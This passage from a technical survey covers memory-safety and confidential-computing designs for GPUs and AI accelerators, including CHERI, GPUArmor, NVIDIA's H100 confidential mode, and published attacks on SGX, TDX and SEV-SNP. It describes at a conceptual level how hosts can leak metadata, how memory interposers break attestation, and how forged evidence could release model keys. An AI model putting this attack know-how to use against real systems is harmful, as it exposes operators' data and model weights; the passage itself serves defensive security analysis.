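The prototype is much simpler than a data-centre GPU. It has 32-bit addresses, a single multiprocessor and no caches, and it runs at 180 MHz on a reprogrammable chip. The test programs include matrix multiplication but no complete neural network. The compression should carry over to larger GPUs, because it depends on how warps work and not on the number of multiprocessors. No one has measured how 128-bit capabilities would affect a GPU with thousands of times the memory traffic. Naylor and colleagues also limited their tests to spatial errors. The validity bit lets a system find and cancel old pointers,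 which is how CHERI prevents use-after-free on CPUs, but they left this for later.

### Guarding an accelerator from outside

Many accelerators have no instruction set to extend, and their buyers can't change the circuits. Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators*, put the check outside the accelerator instead. Their CapChecker is a circuit between an unmodified accelerator and main memory, in a system whose CPU already uses CHERI. For an accelerator that multiplies matrix A by matrix B to get matrix C, it works as follows:

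1. The CPU program allocates memory for the three matrices, which gives it a capability for each.
2. The driver copies the three capabilities into CapChecker's table, over a connection that the accelerator can't use.
3. When the accelerator tries to read or write memory, CapChecker identifies the task and the matrix, looks up the capability, and checks the address and the type of access.
4. CapChecker forwards a valid request to memory. It blocks an invalid one and alerts the CPU, and the driver then ends the task and clears its buffers.

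This addresses the confused deputy attacks described earlier, because the accelerator has no access rights of its own. It can use only the capabilities that came with the job, and an ordinary application can't pass on a capability for the operating system's memory because it doesn't have one.

CapChecker also protects the CPU's capabilities. An accelerator without CHERI support might widen the bounds of a capability in shared memory and leave its validity bit set. CapChecker clears the bit on every write from the accelerator, so the altered capability stops working.

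The protection's precision depends on the accelerator. If it has a separate memory port for each matrix, CapChecker can match each request to the right capability. If everything goes through one port, a read past the end of A looks the same as a valid read from B. CapChecker can then use the top 8 bits of each address as a label for the buffer. An accelerator that calculates addresses from malicious input might change the label and reach another buffer in the same task, but it couldn't reach another task's memory.

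Cheng and colleagues tested 19 benchmark programs, each with its own automatically generated accelerator. The average slowdown was 1.4%, and most programs stayed within 5%. One very short program took 30% longer (5,020 clock cycles instead of 3,863) because the fixed delay made up much of its running time.

The circuit added about 15% to the area of these small systems. Its size depends on how many buffers the accelerator uses at once, not on how much arithmetic it does, so the percentage would be smaller on a larger accelerator. Cheng and colleagues estimate that a very small accelerator with only a few buffers would need less than 1% extra area.

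The design excludes accelerators that allocate memory while they run, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs. It assumes that the operating system and drivers are correct, and it relies on the drivers to prevent use-after-free. It does not address side channels or physical attacks. Naylor and colleagues add that an outside checker suits GPUs badly because it can't easily identify which of a GPU's many pointers produced a given request, and it can't check accesses to memory inside the GPU.

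### Why an IOMMU isn't precise enough

An IOMMU grants access by the page, which is usually 4,096 bytes. If two customers' 1,000-byte buffers share a page, an accelerator with permission to read the first can also read the second.

The operating system can avoid this by giving every buffer its own pages, but then the IOMMU needs more entries. A 16 KB matrix takes four entries in an IOMMU and one in CapChecker. A 40 MB matrix, which is realistic for a language model, takes almost 10,000 entries in an IOMMU and still only one in CapChecker. Larger pages reduce the number of entries but make the protection even coarser for small buffers.

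An IOMMU is still useful alongside CapChecker because it also translates addresses, which operating systems need in order to move memory around and run virtual machines. Cheng and colleagues suggest using capabilities to check permissions and a much simpler IOMMU to translate addresses. Small embedded devices, which often have no IOMMU because it takes up too much silicon, would gain the most from CapChecker.

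### Checking bounds without larger pointers

Other designs leave pointers at their normal size and keep the bounds in a separate table. The difficulty is finding the right entry quickly.

GPUShield uses the top bits of each pointer as an entry number in a table of bounds that the driver fills before the program starts. Its designers report an average slowdown of only 0.8%. But the 57-bit addresses of recent processors leave only seven bits, enough for 128 pieces of memory. Ibn Ziad and colleagues at NVIDIA found that five of their 28 test programs exceeded that limit. The table also can't change while the program runs, so GPUShield misses use-after-free errors. A more basic weakness, which Naylor and colleagues point out, is that nothing protects the entry number, so an attacker who corrupts a pointer can choose a different entry or mark the pointer as exempt from checks.

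*cuCatch*, an earlier NVIDIA debugging tool for CUDA programs, works entirely in software. It looks up the bounds from the address itself, which avoids the limit of 128, but its table takes up 12.5% of memory. In simulations by Ibn Ziad and colleagues, it slowed programs by almost 36% on average.

GPUArmor is an attempt to speed up cuCatch with new hardware. When a program allocates memory, GPUArmor records the memory's start address and size along with a random 7-bit number, and puts the same number in the unused top bits of the pointer. The compiler finds the original pointer from which the program calculates other addresses, and adds an instruction that looks up its record once. Before each access, another new instruction checks the address against the bounds and compares the two numbers. When the program frees the memory, GPUArmor changes the recorded number, so old pointers no longer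 match.

Searching the records is slow, but a cache with eight entries on each multiprocessor avoids nearly all of the searches. This works because none of the test programs used more than eight pieces of memory at a time, even though some had over a thousand allocated.

GPUArmor slowed programs by 8% on average. An earlier version of the paper, *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025), reported 2.3%, mostly because its baseline was programs that already contained the new instructions but ignored them. Adding those instructions disrupts the compiler's other optimisations, which causes about 6 of the 8 percentage points. A better compiler might avoid those 6 points, but until one exists, 8% is the fairer figure. In a test designed to defeat the small cache, the slowdown was 65%.

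*CuSafe*, by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, complicates the case for new hardware because it describes software that runs on existing NVIDIA GPUs. The software combines a marked pointer with bounds stored next to the data. Across 44 programs, including two LLaMA language models, it slowed execution by 13% on average and used 0.3% more memory. The project page reports an overhead of under 15% for LLaMA 3 8B. That slowdown may be too much for a company that runs a model at full capacity all day, but it is acceptable for testing and for anyone with spare computing power.

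| System | What has to change | Average slowdown | How it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHERI-SIMT | GPU circuits and compiler | 1.6% | Research GPU, 14 programs |
| CapChecker | Circuit beside the accelerator, CHERI CPU | 1.4% | Simulated circuits, 19 programs |
| GPUShield | GPU circuits, driver and compiler | 0.8% | Simulation |
| GPUArmor | GPU circuits and compiler | 8% | Simulated NVIDIA GPU, 28 programs |
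| cuCatch | Software only | Almost 36% | Same simulation as GPUArmor |
| CuSafe | Software only | 13% | Existing NVIDIA GPUs, 44 programs |

Only the GPUArmor and cuCatch figures are directly comparable, because the other tests used different programs and machines. The 28 programs used to test GPUArmor come mainly from scientific computing, and none come from machine learning.

The slowdowns also don't measure how much protection each system gives. GPUArmor is meant to protect honest programs that have bugs. Attackers who can run their own GPU code can leave out the checking instructions. In a second mode, GPUArmor's hardware checks accesses without the compiler's help, but the 2025 version skips pointers whose top bits are all zero so that older code keeps working. An attacker could presumably use such pointers to avoid the checks. CHERI has no such exception, which matters when strangers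 share a GPU.

Machine learning software poses a problem for all of these systems. Frameworks such as PyTorch save time by requesting large blocks of GPU memory and dividing them up themselves. GPUArmor records only the large block, so it can't detect an overflow from one tensor into another within that block. CHERI can protect individual tensors, but only if somebody changes the framework to narrow the bounds each time it allocates one.

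### Memory tagging

Putting a random number in pointers, as GPUArmor does, is a form of *memory tagging*. Usually, the hardware gives each small piece of memory a number, the *memory tag*, and each pointer carries the tag of the memory it should access. If the pointer's tag doesn't match the memory's, the access fails. Unlike an authentication tag, a memory tag doesn't use a secret key.

Memory tagging is weaker than a capability because two pieces of memory can have the same tag by chance. Arm's version has 4-bit tags, so a stray pointer will match about one time in 16. GPUArmor has 126 usable values, which lowers the chance of a match to about 0.8%. Software can improve on these odds for the most common overflows by always giving neighbouring pieces of memory different tags. None of the GPU tagging schemes that Ibn Ziad and colleagues compared can detect an overflow between fields of the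 same data structure, because the fields have the same tag.

The other problem is storing the tags. Arm's scheme keeps one tag for every 16 bytes, which increases memory use by about 3%. On a simulated GPU, a similar scheme slowed programs by 10%, mostly because the GPU had to fetch the tags. GPUArmor's hardware-only mode stores one tag per allocation instead, and slowed the same programs by 2.2%. Another proposal stores the tags in the error-correcting bits and adds no delay, but Ibn Ziad and colleagues warn that an attacker could use Rowhammer to bypass the check.

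Apple brought memory tagging to a mass market with Memory Integrity Enforcement, which was introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025 and builds on Arm's tags. It checks each memory access as it happens, so an attacker who guesses a tag wrong normally crashes the program before gaining anything. Apple combined the tags with memory allocators that keep different types of data apart. It also added measures to stop side channels from revealing the tags, because an attacker who learns the right tag no longer has to guess.

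The macOS exploit that Calif built with help from Anthropic's Mythos model shows the limits of such defences. An exploit can succeed without defeating the tag check, either by using an overflow inside a single data structure or by making a program change its own data through a valid pointer. Memory tagging removes many easy attacks and makes the remaining ones take longer to develop, but that delay shrinks if AI systems speed up the search for a way around it.

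CHERI's bounds checks are deterministic, so repeated guessing would not help an attacker get past them. But an attacker can misuse a valid capability, and a chip with CHERI still needs protection against flaws in a program's logic.

### Isolating the driver

A GPU driver can do a lot of damage with valid pointers. One Linux driver has over three million lines of code, and the part inside the kernel has full control of the machine. In *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments*, Metzger, Markettos and colleagues cite Google figures showing that four of the nine Android zero-days that gave attackers higher privileges in 2023 were in GPU drivers.

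Compiling the kernel with capabilities would stop many of these attacks, because most start with a spatial or temporal error. It would not stop someone who hides malicious code in the driver before release. Metzger and colleagues describe a two-line backdoor that gives an ordinary program administrator rights by changing its user ID to zero. The driver legitimately holds a capability that leads to that ID, so CHERI would not block the change.

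Their remedy was to move a driver for Arm's Mali GPUs out of the kernel and into an ordinary process, with no direct access to the kernel's data. They left the code that manages the GPU's page tables in a small, separately checked kernel component, because a malicious driver could otherwise map any memory. They also built a second version that uses CHERI to put the driver and the application in separate *compartments* of one address space. Each compartment has capabilities only for its own memory and whatever the other shares with it.

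| Driver | Average slowdown, computing | Worst case, computing | Average slowdown, graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 7.9% | 48.2% | 5.5% |
| CHERI compartment | 6% | 36.6% | 5% |

The compartment is faster because the CPU doesn't have to switch page tables each time the application calls the driver, but the gain is modest. Most of the security comes from moving the driver, which any chip with ordinary page tables allows, so an operating system maker could do it now. Moving the driver would also have limited the damage from GPUBreach's attack on it.

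Compartments also add a risk of Spectre-type attacks. Processors have some protection against these attacks between address spaces, but the two compartments share an address space. Code in one compartment could train the branch predictor so that the other speculatively runs the wrong instructions. Metzger and colleagues propose a small processor change to prevent this. Without it, a designer who chooses compartments gives up some protection against side channels to gain about two percentage points of speed.

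Splitting the kernel itself into compartments would let the driver stay where it is, but Metzger and colleagues consider this highly invasive. Engineers would have to add security boundaries to many internal interfaces that were not designed to resist attack, and recovering from a fault would be harder.

### Who is building this

CHERI has spread further among CPUs than among accelerators. Arm built Morello, an experimental server processor, and Microsoft and Codasip have designed smaller processors with CHERI. Government guidance on memory safety also mentions CHERI. But when Metzger and colleagues did their work, Morello was the only CHERI system with a working GPU driver. Cheng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no modern accelerator supported CHERI natively. CHERI-SIMT has since shown that a GPU can support it, but it is only a research design.

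Pointer size is probably a bigger commercial obstacle than the 1.6% slowdown. Doubling it changes the layout of every data structure that contains a pointer, so the application, its libraries and the driver all need recompiling together. The CPU also needs CHERI if it is to exchange capabilities with the accelerator. GPUArmor keeps 64-bit pointers so that CUDA programs still work with existing libraries. Something like it is therefore the easier first step for NVIDIA, although it protects less.

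The prospects are better for NPUs in embedded devices, where one company often controls the processor, the accelerator and all the software. CapChecker doesn't require a new accelerator, but the company would still have to choose a CHERI processor before tape-out because a driver update can't add validity bits to memory.

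## How can a GPU run a model that its host cannot read?

Capabilities limit what a program can access, but CHERI and CapChecker both rely on the operating system to assign them correctly. A company that rents GPUs may not want to trust the provider's operating system or hypervisor. For ordinary computing, it can use a confidential virtual machine, which Intel processors support through TDX and AMD processors through SEV.

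The protection covers only the CPU and the memory it encrypts. The CPU keeps devices out of that memory because a malicious device could copy it. Disks and network cards can work around this with little difficulty, since they only need to store or carry data that software has already encrypted. But a GPU has to calculate with the data, so it needs a way to decrypt it and memory that the host cannot read.

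### Research designs before NVIDIA's

Graviton, a design published in 2018, modifies the GPU's command processor, which reads each job's settings and configures the multiprocessors to run it. Jobs have to pass through that unit, so it is a sensible place to enforce rules against a hostile host. Gu and colleagues note that Graviton's designers could test it only by emulation because NVIDIA's GPUs are closed to outsiders.

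HIX (2019) changed the interconnect between the CPU and the GPU and used Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects a single process instead of a whole virtual machine. HIX did not defend against physical attacks on the PCIe bus or the GPU's memory.

In 2023, researchers published a TEE for the intelligence processing unit (IPU), an AI chip made by Graphcore. Designers can generally change the hardware of such chips more freely than that of a mass-market GPU. This TEE did not help customers whose software needed NVIDIA's GPUs. Other teams tried to protect unmodified GPUs with software. SAGE, for example, used an SGX program on the CPU to check the GPU, and Honeycomb analysed GPU programs as they were loaded.

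NVIDIA could change its own hardware, and its H100 became the first commercial GPU with confidential computing. According to NVIDIA, the two previous generations of its data-centre GPUs added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware and defences against fault injection, and the H100's Hopper generation added the root of trust on the chip. The idea for the H100's protected memory came from an older video feature, in which any unit that read from the protected video area failed if it then tried to write outside it.

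### How an H100 starts in confidential mode

NVIDIA has published only overviews of the system, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of how it works. They modified NVIDIA's open-source kernel drivers and the cryptographic library that its closed software uses, recorded what these did, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They couldn't observe the firmware inside the GPU, so their account of it is partly inference.

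Three small processors on the GPU share the security work:

| Processor | Main jobs |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the GSP's firmware |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on keys with the driver |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Uses the fused device key, signs attestation reports, checks commands and erases memory |

NVIDIA's own sources differ on which processor handles attestation. It is the FSP in a company talk and SEC2 in the patents. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

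The GPU becomes ready for confidential work in five steps:

1. The FSP boots, checks NVIDIA's signature on the GSP's firmware and launches it. The GSP then verifies and starts SEC2, although the details remain hidden inside the GPU.
2. The GSP and the driver in the confidential virtual machine agree on a shared secret, using an industry protocol called SPDM. They derive all their other keys from it.
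3. The GPU blocks the host from most of its memory and control registers.
4. The GPU produces a signed attestation report, and software in the virtual machine checks it.
5. If the report passes, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

The shared secret produces 44 keys. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 belong to the eight copy engines. Each engine has one pair of keys for applications and another for the kernel, and each pair has one key for data going in and one for data coming out. Each channel also keeps counters that go up with every encryption. Like the version numbers described earlier, they stop replay attacks.

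The GPU closes most of its memory to the host, and this closed part is called the *compute protected region*. Once a compute unit has used this region, the hardware stops it from reaching any memory outside the region. Copy engines can still move data out, but they encrypt it first. When the GPU leaves confidential mode, SEC2 can trigger a reset that deletes the keys and wipes the memory before the host can read it. A provider can then give the GPU to another customer.

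Gu and colleagues tested the barrier around the control registers by reading a 16 MB range of addresses, four bytes at a time, on two H100s. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, or about 0.02%, and nearly all the rest returned zero. No public document explains what those 1,042 locations do, and they want NVIDIA to say why the host needs them. The scan only read the registers, so it does not show which ones a host can change.

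### Checking the GPU before releasing the weights

The attestation software collects five certificates, which link the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It discards the root certificate the driver supplied and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

The report contains 64 measurements, cryptographic fingerprints of components such as firmware and settings. The software compares them with the values NVIDIA publishes for that version of the driver and firmware, and the GPU fails the check if any measurement doesn't match.

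A compromised virtual machine could hand even a genuine GPU's results to an attacker, so NVIDIA's remote attestation service checks the CPU's measurements of the virtual machine together with the GPU's report. According to NVIDIA, the key server releases the model's decryption key only if both pass. The check normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual requests.

### Moving data across an untrusted bus

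The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, and the CPU can't read the GPU's protected region. They exchange data through a *staging buffer*, an area of main memory that the host can read. NVIDIA calls it a bounce buffer. For a model's weights, the process works like this:

1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the weights with a copy engine's key and places the result in the staging buffer.
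2. The copy engine fetches the encrypted weights over PCIe.
3. It checks the authentication tag and decrypts the weights into the protected region.

The copy engine encrypts results before they leave the GPU. A hostile host can see or destroy the encrypted data, but can't read it or alter it unnoticed.

In confidential mode, the command queues for most work must also be inside the protected region, where the driver can't write. Gu and colleagues traced how the driver that manages memory shared between CPU and GPU still submits work. It sends SEC2 a set of signed commands, which SEC2 checks and uses to set up 16 launch channels on the GPU. Each channel then alternates between a fixed command that decrypts the next job and the job itself.

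### Why the GPU's own memory stays readable

Data in the protected region is plaintext. The arithmetic units need readable data, but memory can hold it encrypted, and the designs described earlier decrypt data only as it enters the chip. NVIDIA instead relies on the H100's package to keep attackers away from the memory inside it. NVIDIA therefore has to encrypt data only at the PCIe connection, which is much slower than the memory. This avoids the hundreds of encryption engines that, by the earlier estimate, fast memory would need.

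The reasoning is weaker for some newer products. NVIDIA also offers confidential computing on the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose GDDR7 memory sits in separate chips on the circuit board, where an attacker can reach it without opening the processor's package.

Plaintext memory also makes the firewall and the virtual machine more important, because they are the only protection the weights have against an intruder. The next section covers several flaws that researchers have found in TDX and SEV.

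### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues examined six paths between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU:

| Path | What it carries | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to and from the GSP | Management commands and replies | Addresses, queue positions and message headers |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Blocks of 8 to 4,096 bytes | Differences in timing |
| Fault reports | Details of failed memory accesses | A pointer that moves when a report arrives |
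| Shared-memory management | Page copies and page-table changes | The queue and completion signals of the SEC2 channel |
| Memory erasing | Commands to wipe freed memory | The commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, user data and GPU programs | Uncertain, because the software is closed |

The clearest weakness was in the messages to the GSP. The driver encrypts their contents but not the structures that organise them. One of these is a table listing the address of every page in the queues, and its first entry is the table's own address. A host can therefore find the table by searching memory for a page that begins with its own address. The table leads the host to the headers of all the messages, and it can identify the type of command in a longer message with high accuracy from the number of parts.

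The host can also alter the pointers that mark the next message to read or write. Gu and colleagues warn that this could make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, though they don't describe carrying out such an attack. They recommend encrypting the structures as well as the contents.

The timing leak is smaller. Across 4,394 transfers, blocks of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than blocks of 256 bytes or less. A host that timed the transfers could learn roughly how much data moved, but not what it was.

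SEC2 can decrypt data and check signatures, but it can't encrypt, so it has no protected way to notify the driver when it finishes erasing memory. A host can't forge the erase command, because SEC2 checks its signature, but it can tamper with the completion signal and might make the driver treat memory as erased when it still contains data. Gu and colleagues don't test this, and they say that only NVIDIA can explain why SEC2 lacks encryption.

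The CUDA path matters most to a model's owner, but it has the least direct evidence. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch the keys for SEC2 and the copy engines and use them in cryptographic operations. From this they infer that CUDA encrypts the weights and programs it sends. They couldn't see how it protects the settings and arguments used to launch each program, so they could only say how a safe design should protect them.

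None of these findings allowed the host to read weights or prompts. Gu and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that the system protects most of the data but not always the information around it. They reported everything to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper doesn't include a reply from the company. NVIDIA has made at least one related improvement. Earlier drivers signed erase commands with a key that was also used for other purposes, and newer ones use a separate key.

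The tests ran on a server with eight H100s, but each virtual machine had only one because the server's software didn't support confidential computing across several GPUs. The results may not apply to later drivers or to Blackwell GPUs.

### The price of compatibility

NVIDIA added confidential computing on top of its existing drivers and hardware units so that customers can turn it on without changing their applications. Those units sent data in different ways, so the system has several data paths, each with its own formats, queues and keys. Gu and colleagues argue that this made the system more complicated, widened the attack surface and made its security harder to judge.

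This supports the earlier argument that compatibility layers enlarge the trusted computing base. A design made from scratch might have used one encrypted path for everything, with no readable headers for designers to overlook. But it would have required new drivers, and perhaps new applications, which could have left most customers with no protection.

Most of the damage also looks repairable. NVIDIA built encryption hardware into the GSP and the copy engines early, so it could probably now protect the exposed message headers with new firmware and drivers. SEC2's inability to encrypt may be harder to fix if it comes from the circuit.

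### Several GPUs working together

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU connection. On Hopper, up to eight GPUs can serve one confidential virtual machine in a mode called Protected PCIe. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic readable, because encrypting it would have slowed it too much. Someone who could tap the NVLink connections or the switches between them might read or change a model's intermediate results.

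Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt NVLink traffic. The sending GPU encrypts the data and puts it in a small unprotected part of its memory. The receiving GPU copies the data and decrypts it into its own protected region. Each pair of GPUs needs its own keys, since neither can access the other's protected region.

Confidential computing across multiple GPUs took time to reach customers. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) still listed the B200, a Blackwell GPU, as supporting confidential computing on only one GPU at a time. NVIDIA has since said that its B200 and B300 systems support it across up to eight GPUs, with NVLink encryption.

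NVIDIA's newest generation extends the protection to a whole rack. The company's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus in the rack. The independent analysis by Gu and colleagues covers only the H100, so it does not test these claims. A larger domain keeps more traffic away from the host, but it puts more chips and firmware inside the trusted computing base.

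### Letting the GPU read private memory directly

The staging buffer slows the system and adds another point where software could leave data unencrypted. In tests on Blackwell, *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that the main cause of slowdown was the path between the virtual machine and the GPU, not the GPU's own calculations.

*Trusted I/O* removes the buffer. It lets an approved device read and write the virtual machine's private memory, with the PCIe hardware doing the encryption:

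1. The GPU proves its identity and firmware to a trusted manager on the CPU side, which passes the evidence to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine decides whether to accept the GPU.
3. The IOMMU gives the GPU access to that virtual machine's private memory and blocks other devices.
4. The PCIe hardware encrypts the packets at one end of the link and decrypts them at the other. A marked bit identifies trusted traffic.

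Two industry standards make this possible. TDISP governs how a device joins and leaves a virtual machine, and IDE encrypts the link. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the CPU and the GPU must both support TDISP and IDE, and that any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted packets through. A software update can't add these features to a machine whose chips lack them.

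Trusted I/O was not yet usable on NVIDIA's GPUs in early 2026. Gu and colleagues cite driver notes showing that Hopper and Blackwell still relied on staging buffers. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, with more planned for later versions. Blackwell's designers therefore had to put the circuits into the chip well before software could use them.

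Direct access also requires more trust in the GPU. With a staging buffer, faulty GPU firmware can reach only the data that the virtual machine sends. With trusted I/O, it could reach private memory that the GPU doesn't need. GPUBreach showed how much an attacker can do from a corrupted GPU, so the IOMMU should still limit the GPU to the pages that each job uses.

### Adding protection around the accelerator

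Other researchers put most of the protection in the CPU's trusted software. Much of this work uses the Confidential Compute Architecture, which Arm announced in 2021. Its confidential virtual machines are called *realms*. On every memory access, hardware checks a table to see whether the processor or device may use that piece of memory. Only the *monitor*, the most privileged firmware on the chip, can change the table.

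ACAI, a design from ETH Zurich, extends these checks to GPUs and other accelerators on PCIe. Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, in *ACAI*, point out that encrypting the link doesn't solve the problem by itself. The untrusted hypervisor normally programs the IOMMU, so it could direct a realm's GPU to the wrong memory or give an attacker's device access to the realm. It could also obtain the link's encryption keys. ACAI's trusted software therefore enforces five rules:

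- Each accelerator receives an identity that nobody can forge, after passing attestation.
- Only one realm can own and configure an accelerator.
- The realm and its accelerator translate addresses in the same way, so a hypervisor can't show them different versions of memory.
- No two addresses in a realm lead to the same physical page.
- No two accelerators can reach the same page of protected memory.

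ACAI copies data once per transfer, compared with three times for a staging buffer, and needs no encryption in software. It requires no new hardware beyond what Arm's architecture already specifies. But the accelerator must have its own TEE and the PCIe link must support encryption, so ACAI can't protect a GPU designed without either. The accelerator's driver runs inside the realm and must also be trusted. ACAI's performance figures are estimates from a simulator and an older Arm board, because no available CPU had the new features.

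CAGE, a later design for the same architecture, keeps the driver out of the trusted computing base. Wang, Lu and colleagues observe in *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA* that a driver doesn't need to see the data for most of its work, such as allocating memory and scheduling jobs. In CAGE, the untrusted driver prepares a dummy job with empty buffers. The monitor checks the job, replaces the dummy with the real program and data, and blocks all other access to the accelerator's memory before the job starts.

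The GPU version adds 1,301 lines of code, compared with the millions in some drivers, and support for reprogrammable chips adds another 140. CAGE works with Arm's Mali GPUs, which share memory with the CPU, and with chips connected over PCIe. In tests, it slowed programs by about 10% to 16%.

That makes CAGE the better choice for an accelerator whose maker never planned for confidential computing. But it has to assume that the accelerator's hardware and firmware are neither malicious nor faulty. NVIDIA's design can check the firmware through secure boot and attestation because the GPU has its own root of trust. CAGE also puts its code in the monitor, where a mistake could expose every realm on the machine. It requires no changes to the accelerator, but it needs a CPU with Arm's memory checks built into the silicon.

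## What do broken secure processors teach accelerator designers?

A confidential GPU is only as safe as the confidential virtual machine on the CPU beside it. Intel and AMD built TEEs into their processors to keep out hostile host software, but researchers have broken the three main ones, Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Some of the breaks came from ordinary bugs, but the most serious came from decisions that accelerator designers also face, about speed, memory size and who configures the machine.

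### Intel SGX

Intel introduced SGX in 2015. It lets a program put code and data in an *enclave*, a region of memory that the operating system and hypervisor can't read. The Intel paper *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2021) describes two protections. Encryption protects data that leaves the processor's package. Inside the package, the data is unencrypted, and access checks stop other software from accessing it.

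Those checks were not enough, because an enclave shares caches and other circuits with the software it is meant to be protected from. In 2017, researchers at Graz University of Technology used this shared hardware as a side channel to recover an encryption key from an enclave within five minutes. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack exploited the L1 Terminal Fault flaw described earlier, using speculative execution to read enclave data from the processor's cache. In 2020, SGAxe leaked the keys that sign attestation reports, so an attacker could pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine SGX one.

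None of these attacks needed physical access. SGX still lets a hostile operating system schedule the enclave and control the hardware settings. The operating system can make an enclave repeat the same steps until a faint signal becomes clear. One group caused errors inside enclaves by changing the processor's voltage and frequency.

Intel released mitigations for Foreshadow, SGAxe and the voltage attack, although it did not claim that SGX stopped side channels in general. It then dropped SGX from its consumer Core processors, starting with the 11th generation, but kept it on Xeon server processors. It isn't clear how far the attacks influenced that decision. As a result, PCs with the new chips could not play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs with licensed software, which relied on SGX. An accelerator maker that withdrew a security feature could likewise break software its customers use.

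### Giving up replay protection for more memory

The original SGX detected replay with an integrity tree, which limited how much memory it could protect. *SecScale* (2024) gives the limit as 128 or 256 MB, and other researchers give 512 MB. That was enough for a password manager but not for the whole applications cloud customers wanted to run.

Going from 512 MB to 1 TB with the same on-chip storage would have taken four more levels of the tree. *SecDDR* (2022) describes the slowdown from such trees as a major obstacle to selling complete memory protection. It notes that AMD's SEV and Intel's encryption of all main memory lacked replay protection.

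Intel removed the tree from its server version of SGX. The new encryption uses the data's address but no version number, so it is *deterministic*, meaning that the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory can see when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier one.

The tree had also detected *aliases*, two addresses that lead to the same place in memory. Software can use an alias to get around the access checks. Intel replaced this protection with a marker bit stored beside the data and a check by trusted firmware at startup. It kept encryption with integrity and replay protection for the link between processor packages, which had no large store of data to cover.

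Johnson and colleagues acknowledged what the server version had lost. Their comparison lists no integrity or replay protection against physical attacks on memory, and lists confidentiality only against an attacker who sees the ciphertext once and doesn't watch it change. Later attacks exploited these gaps.

### Cheap hardware on the memory bus

Battering RAM and TEE.fail both use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Researchers disclosed the attacks in 2025 and presented them at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

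Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. It followed BadRAM, a 2024 attack that used memory aliases. Intel and AMD had since blocked BadRAM with software fixes. A startup check is reliable only if memory that behaves properly during the check continues to do so. Battering RAM's interposer can behave normally during the check and create aliases afterwards. KU Leuven says the interposer cost less than 50 euros.

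According to Intel, the attack can read and write SGX-protected memory and reach assets including attestation keys. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks SEV-SNP. It works on DDR4, the previous generation of memory.

The TEE.fail attack reads DDR5 memory traffic without altering it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*Poster: TEE.fail*, 2026) built their setup from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated the cost at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system.

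The attack relies on deterministic encryption. To sign a message, the processor repeatedly reads from a small table of values. Each value has a recognisable ciphertext, so the order of the reads reveals the secret key. One signature was enough to recover the key that Intel certifies as the basis for both SGX and TDX attestation on that machine. An attacker with this key can sign any report, even for software running with no protection. The machine was fully updated, and its attestation status showed this.

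AMD's Zen 5 server processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues used such a device to extract signing keys from a confidential virtual machine running on one of these processors. The signing code ran in constant time, which prevents timing leaks but doesn't stop equal values from having equal ciphertexts.

Authentication tags help against some of these attacks. Newer Xeons have an integrity mode that stores a 28-bit tag in the memory's error-correcting bits, and Intel says this adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. A simple interposer can redirect the data but can't replay those extra bits.

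An authentication tag can't reveal replay unless it covers a version number. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an interposer that costs under $200 and silently drops writes to memory, so the processor reads the old encrypted data as if it were current.

### What TEE.fail meant for GPU attestation

TEE.fail compromised the CPU's half of the evidence that a verifier checks, without breaking NVIDIA's GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's report and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They could then run GPU workloads without any TEE while passing NVIDIA's checks. They demonstrated this on an application that hosted programming notebooks and an interface to a language model, both built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network.

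A key server that accepted this evidence would release a model's decryption key to an unprotected machine. The H100's in-package memory would not prevent this, because the failure happened in the DDR5 memory next to the CPU.

A designer could reduce this dependence by having the key server encrypt the model's key for one specific GPU, so the CPU never holds it. The GPU would also have to check the programs it runs, since a hostile host could otherwise load one that copies the weights out.

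### Fabricked: the lock nobody checked

Fabricked, the ETH Zurich attack on AMD's server processors, needed no physical access. SEV-SNP depends on a small security processor that sets up a table in main memory. The table records which software may use each page, and the hardware checks it to keep the hypervisor out of confidential virtual machines.

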